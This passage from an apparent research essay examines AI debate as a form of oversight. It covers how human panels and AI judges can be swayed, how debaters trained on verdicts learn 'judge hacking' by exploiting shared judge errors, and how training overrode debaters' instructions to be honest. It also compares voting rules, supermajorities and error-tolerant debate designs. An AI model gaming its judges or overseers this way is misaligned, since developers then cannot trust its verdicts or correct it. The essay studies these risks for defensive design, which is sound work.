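Groups followed the program more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and all three differences in reliance were statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not significant, and it was no larger than majority voting would produce. If three independent people were each right 55.3% of the time, their majority would be right 57.9% of the time.

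Accuracy barely differed because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool. At that level, what the groups gained by following good advice they lost by following bad advice. If people kept following the program at the same rates whatever its accuracy, the results would change like this:

| How often the program is right | Individuals right | Groups right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 52% | 45% |
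| 57% | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 61% | 72% |

In this experiment, groups were worse overseers than individuals when the AI system was wrong and nobody had told them how often that happened. Oversight matters most in those cases, though in practice people would probably adjust once they saw how good the system was.

In the chat logs, many groups opened the discussion with the program's prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This may be one reason why groups leaned on the program.

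Such tie-breaking could explain why groups relied on the program more than individuals did. Suppose each person independently leans towards the program's answer 60% of the time, as individuals did. Groups of three deciding by majority would then follow it 65% of the time. Pairs would split 48% of the time, and if every split pair deferred to the program, pairs would follow it 84% of the time. Averaged over the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, groups would follow it 74% of the time, close to the 73% that Chiang and colleagues observed. This doesn't prove that tie-breaking was the cause, but it shows that groups can rely more on a machine even if no member trusts it more. A panel that includes an AI judge could have the same problem whenever its human members disagree.

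Groups also had some advantages. Individuals were much less confident when they went against the program, but groups were not. Groups that correctly overruled it rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals, a small but significant difference. Groups were also about equally accurate for Black and white defendants (57% and 59%), while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white defendants.

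When the program and the final decision were both right, group members gave more of the credit to the program, and less to themselves, than people working alone did. They did not shift more of the blame to the program when the decision was wrong.

Before the experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how far each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. Groups whose members differed more in this respect followed COMPAS less but were no more accurate. A more varied panel may therefore defer less to an AI system without being better at judging when to defer.

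People misuse advice from other people too. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which studies the effect of showing someone other people's opinions next to an AI recommendation, cites earlier research in which decision-makers wrongly discounted a human adviser's suggestions or relied too heavily on poor ones. Adding other people's opinions may therefore not stop someone from misusing AI advice.

A more targeted remedy is to add a dissenting voice. Groups do not always use AI advice appropriately, so Chiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, examine groups in which an AI model takes this role. In an AI debate, the opposing debater already does so. Judges who disagree with each other also have no single AI answer to defer to, so the extra deference that groups showed to COMPAS may largely disappear. That deference could return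 if the panel also saw an AI judge's verdict.

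## What changes when AI systems are trained to win a panel's verdict

In most experiments with human judges, the arguments are fixed in advance or come from a model that had no chance to learn what sways those particular judges. COMPAS, for example, made the same predictions whatever the groups did with them, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment got no feedback on which of their arguments had worked. But training a debater to win a panel's verdict rewards whatever arguments succeed, so the debater gradually learns what sways that panel.

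Once AI systems are trained to win a panel's verdict, the question becomes how often judges go wrong on the most misleading debate that a debater could learn to produce. This is a worst-case test, whereas an average-case test measures how often judges go wrong on debates drawn from some ordinary set. Carro and colleagues say their results concern the average case, because their debaters argued for assigned statements.

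Studies that trained AI systems with AI judges have observed judge hacking, in which a system learns to win through the judge's errors. Wells and colleagues (2026) observed it in mathematical reasoning, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, observed it in models that learn from their own verdicts. Judge hacking may not require full training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that choosing the best of ten arguments was enough to produce it in some cases. Nobody seems to have trained debaters on a human panel's verdicts.

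### Training with and without an opponent

The most encouraging result also comes from an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the model's reward was the share of votes it won. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the vote and earned the share of votes the solver lost.

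Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The two-point gain matters less than accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

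Taking eight votes from one model, which is a kind of panel, did not prevent the hacking on its own, but adding an opponent helped. All eight votes came from the same judge and so shared its weaknesses.

Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. The solver, when told to give wrong answers, stopped doing so during training, apparently because it could win more easily with right ones. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because its reward depended on the solver losing. A developer therefore can't rely on telling debaters to be honest if the verdicts reward something else.

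Kenton and colleagues still think that judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though a model trained only to classify solutions learned to tell right ones from wrong ones. So an honest debater may know the answer but fail to convince the judge.

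These results come from mathematics problems judged by an AI. The researchers expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on questions without a clear-cut answer, and human judges may have weaknesses that the AI judge lacked.

### How selection changes the panel calculation

Suppose a debater can make a hundred kinds of false claim. The first ninety-nine kinds each persuade 40% of judges, and the last kind persuades 60%. Eleven judges vote separately, and six votes decide the verdict. By Condorcet's formula, the panel accepts claims of the first ninety-nine kinds about 25% of the time and claims of the last kind about 75% of the time.

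If an experimenter chose false claims at random, the panel would accept 25% of them and a single judge 40%, so the experimenter might reasonably recommend the panel. But a debater trained on the verdicts would come to rely on the exceptional kind of false claim. The panel would then accept 75% of the debater's false claims, and a single judge 60%.

The panel can speed this up. In a very simple model of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of claim by how often it wins. Against the panel, the exceptional kind wins about three times as often as the others, so it grows from 1% of the debater's false claims to 89% in six rounds. Against a single judge, it wins only 1.5 times as often and reaches 10% in the same six rounds. Real training is more complicated, but a majority vote gives a clearer signal about shared errors than a single judge does, for the same reason that it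 gives a clearer signal about the truth.

A simple majority therefore protects the developer only if no false claim that the debater can find and argue for within the rules would persuade most people. A strong opponent can help by leaving the debater with fewer such claims to use.

The developer could instead require a supermajority. The table gives the probability that a panel accepts a claim under each of four rules, assuming judges vote independently.

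| Claim | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 51 of 101 | 71 of 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, persuades 40% | 25% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| False, persuades 60% | 75% | 12% | 98% | 2% |
| True, persuades 80% | 99% | 62% | 100% | 99% |

Requiring nine votes out of 11 cuts the panel's chance of accepting the more persuasive false claim from 75% to 12%, but the panel then rejects 38% of true claims that would persuade four people in five. Many true claims worth asking an AI system about will be more surprising and persuade fewer people, so the panel will reject them more often.

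A panel of 101 with a threshold of 71 votes can avoid this trade-off, at nine times the cost, but only if the threshold separates true claims from false ones. A panel that large mostly measures whether a claim persuades more than the required share of people. The threshold must therefore be higher than the share persuaded by the most persuasive falsehood and lower than the share persuaded by the truths that the developer wants to accept. If training produced a false claim that persuades 75% of people, the 71-vote rule would accept it 88% of the time. On questions that nobody can check, the developer can't tell where to set the threshold.

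The incentives also depend on how votes are converted into a reward. If the reward is the share of votes won, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a false claim that persuades 60% of people earns 0.6 on average, the same as it would from one randomly chosen judge. Extra judges make the reward less noisy but don't change which arguments it favours. A nine-vote rule does change the incentives, because it makes the gap between the acceptance rates of the true claim and the more persuasive false one about twice as wide as it is under a simple majority.

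This gap matters most in Irving and colleagues' original version of debate, where each debater chooses what to argue. Training should favour the truth as long as the true answer persuades more people than the best available falsehood does. If the falsehood persuades more people, every rule in the table rewards it more, and no voting threshold can reverse that.

### Could enough votes bring accepted falsehoods to zero?

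*Debate*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, attributes a more hopeful view to Samuel Bowman (2024), who has studied debate. According to the chapter, if a large enough group votes on whether an argument is true, the number of false claims it accepts can fall to zero.

The chapter introduces this claim by assuming that training reaches an equilibrium in which debaters can convince judges of many new truths but can't reliably convince them of anything false. If this means that every false claim persuades fewer than half of all judges, the chapter's claim follows from Condorcet's theorem, at least as the group grows without limit. But the assumption then already rules out errors that most judges share, so the vote removes only the scattered errors that remain.

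Even then, the panel may need to be enormous. A false claim that persuades 40% of people wins a majority vote of 101 judges 2% of the time. One that persuades 49% wins 42% of the time, and still 26% of the time with 1,001 judges. Reducing that to 2% takes about 10,000 judges. A debater in training gains from every extra person it persuades, so the share of people persuaded by its false claims would tend to rise towards 50%, and for some claims it might go higher. Enlarging the panel would then make acceptance of those claims nearly certain.

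In an earlier talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a different safeguard. He wanted judges to stay at 50–50 unless they had seen a fully satisfactory case for one answer, even if one debater had clearly performed better. Many debates would then end without a verdict, which he considered acceptable if the remaining verdicts were right. He expected a successful case to be close to a proof, and therefore to take a lot of work to check.

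His own group's results showed the difficulty. When Michael and colleagues ran debates between students, judges who had practised for months still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

An audience member asked whether a debater's best strategy might be to exploit the judges' blind spots. Bowman replied that he imagined a very small group of heavily trained judges, not the general public. He suspected that a careful judge would learn to avoid any fallacy if people pointed it out often enough. If some blind spots survived such training, he said, "then none of this works." This training needs questions with known answers, and Bowman considered it an open question whether the skill would carry over to harder and less familiar subjects.

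### Debate rules that allow for wrong judges

A developer could design a debate so that some mistakes by judges don't change the result, instead of making the judges more reliable. Geoffrey Irving, writing for UK AISI, proposes a way to do this. A long debate breaks a large question into many small ones, and people answer some of them. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

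Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Under the new rule:

1. Bob chooses a classifier *R*, which marks the questions on which he wants to reject the human answer.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
3. He may mark only a small share of questions, so that Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ *ε* when the question *x* is drawn from an agreed distribution *μ*.

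With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up no matter which fraction *ε* of human answers Bob overrules. Suppose people normally face 1,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he overrules it and wins. If she has 25 separate pieces of support and needs 13, he can remove only ten, and she still has 15.

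People who judge ordinary questions accurately may not judge debates accurately, because training can change which questions they face. They might be wrong on only ten of the 1,000 questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to those ten, raising the judges' error rate from 1% to nearly 100%. This is the selection problem at the level of single questions. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

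In practice, Bob's classifier would also be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question when the debate reaches it. Testing the copy on sampled questions would show whether it rejects too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid that.

In the discussion below the post, one reader asks how to measure *ε* on questions without known answers. The reply is that a developer could sometimes get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and more time, and compare these with the ordinary answers. Panels could then audit the judges even if they were too slow and expensive to judge every debate. Another suggestion is to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then reduce it slightly, but this bases the allowance on how much keeps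 the system useful rather than on what is safe.

The same reader objects that Bob might always be able to win. The questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so he could overrule the human answer to every one of them. True claims would then fail along with false ones. A strict supermajority has a milder form of the same problem.

### Human input in a safety case

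A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketch one in UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. One of its three main assumptions is "good human input". Human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates put to people. (The other two assumptions are that debaters do not hold back winning strategies during training, and that they cannot win with false arguments whose flaw is too hard for either side to find.)

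Panels play only a small part in the sketch. A simulated judge decides the debates, and it could imitate either the average of several people's judgements or a judgement sampled from them. As with a reward based on vote shares, both options create the same incentive on average, so neither protects against a mistake that most people make. Buhl and colleagues reduce this risk mainly by excluding value judgements and keeping to research questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias.

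They also propose a stricter check for the system's finished research papers. The developer would hold *n* debates on each paper and use it only if it was judged true in all of them. If separate panels of 11 people decided each debate by majority, a false claim that persuades 60% of people would survive ten debates 6% of the time, and a true one that persuades 80% would survive 89% of the time. That is a much better trade-off than requiring nine votes out of 11, though it could take 110 readings of a debate per paper. A simulated judge would make that many readings practical, but its ten results would not be independent, because a judge that accepts a flawed argument once will probably accept it again.

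Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case along these lines today. They also limit the sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, so the error rate must be low but need not be zero.

### The argument for diverse juries

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a jury whose members share a bias will keep that bias however large it is.

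Suppose judges come from three groups, and a false claim persuades 80% of the first group and 20% of each of the others. A panel of nine judges from the first group would accept the claim by majority vote 98% of the time, while a panel with three judges from each group would accept it 22% of the time. But if the claim persuades 60% of every group, the mixed panel would accept it 73% of the time, as often as a panel of nine from any one group.

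A debater trained against the mixed panel would therefore lose the reward for appealing to one group's prejudices, but would still gain from any error that all three groups share. Diversity makes it harder for the debater to find a falsehood that works, and how much harder depends on how many falsehoods are persuasive across the groups. Nobody has measured this for people, and Carro and colleagues' evidence on diversity comes from AI judges who faced untrained debaters.

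Giving panel members different evidence might also help. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a small experiment in which AI agents choose which parts of an image to show a judge. As the agents became more capable, consultancy misled a fixed judge more often, while debate stayed about equally accurate. But debate barely beat pooling the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, which no agent could use to mislead because no agent had chosen them. In a debate about a long document, a developer could similarly give some panel members random extracts as well as the transcript, though short extracts would often miss the passage that matters.

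### Comparing the designs

The designs below address different problems, so a developer can combine several of them. Their workload is measured in readings of a debate, because no study gives a price per panel verdict.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost per verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private first votes | Copying and cascades | Strong, from conformity experiments | One reading per judge |
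| Anonymous votes | Fear of disapproval | Good, but a visible tally still sways people | Almost nothing extra |
| Diverse membership | Errors confined to one group | Mixed, and mostly from AI judges | Recruitment, and practice debates to measure shared errors |
| Discussion before any vote | Points that some judges missed | Strong on puzzles with a demonstrable answer, but the votes are no longer independent | Reading time plus discussion |
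| Discussion after a private vote | The same, with the first votes preserved | No gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment | Three to ten extra minutes per judge in that experiment |
| Supermajority | False claims that persuade a modest majority | Calculation only | More rejected truths |
| Abstention | Verdicts with weak support | Surer judges were right more often in several experiments | About 3.6 readings per verdict kept, at a confidence threshold of 85 |

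The last figure follows from Carro and colleagues' result that 27.6% of verdicts reached that threshold. An organiser who collects 11 private votes one at a time can stop when six agree, and the verdict will always be the same as if all 11 had been collected. If each judge has an 80% chance of choosing the right answer, this takes about 7.5 readings on average instead of 11.

Private and anonymous votes keep judges from copying one another, but they don't stop a panel from accepting a false claim that persuades most judges individually. Discussion is the only design in the table that could do so without also making the panel reject more true claims. If a false claim persuades 60% of people, at least one of 11 judges will see through it 99.6% of the time. But that judge is likely to convince the others only if she can demonstrate the flaw, so training AI systems against panels that discuss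 would favour false claims whose flaws are hard to demonstrate.

Rules that give some judges more weight are riskier when debaters are trained to win the verdict. Under confidence-weighted voting, one very sure judge can outweigh two less certain ones, as Ana outweighed Ben and Carla in the supersonic debate. A debater rewarded by this rule would gain from making one judge certain, even if it lost the other two. Confidence weighting did best on Carro and colleagues' fixed debates, but that result does not show how well it would work with debaters trained to win under it. An organiser could limit the danger by capping the weight of any one vote.

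Averaging open-ended scores has a similar weakness. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that under standard polling of AI judges, a single corrupted judge can bias the panel's score without limit. They propose a more robust way to combine the scores. A yes-or-no vote avoids the problem because no judge can change the count by more than one.

The effect of letting judges abstain depends on what makes them withhold a verdict. If the organiser discards verdicts below some level of confidence, the debater has a reason to make judges confident, whether with good arguments or bad ones. Bowman's rule is more demanding because the judge has to check the evidence before she becomes confident. It is also harder to enforce, since the organiser sees only the confidence level she reports.

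Before relying on any of these designs, a developer should test it with debaters trained against it. At intervals during training, the developer could hold practice debates on questions with known answers, using the current debaters and judges who have not seen those debaters before. If the panel accepts more false claims while the debaters' reward keeps rising, the debaters are probably learning to hack the reward. With 200 debates over false claims, the developer could estimate an acceptance rate of 25% to within about six percentage points. Each test would require up to 2,200 readings from a panel of 11, and the result would hold only for questions like those in the practice set.
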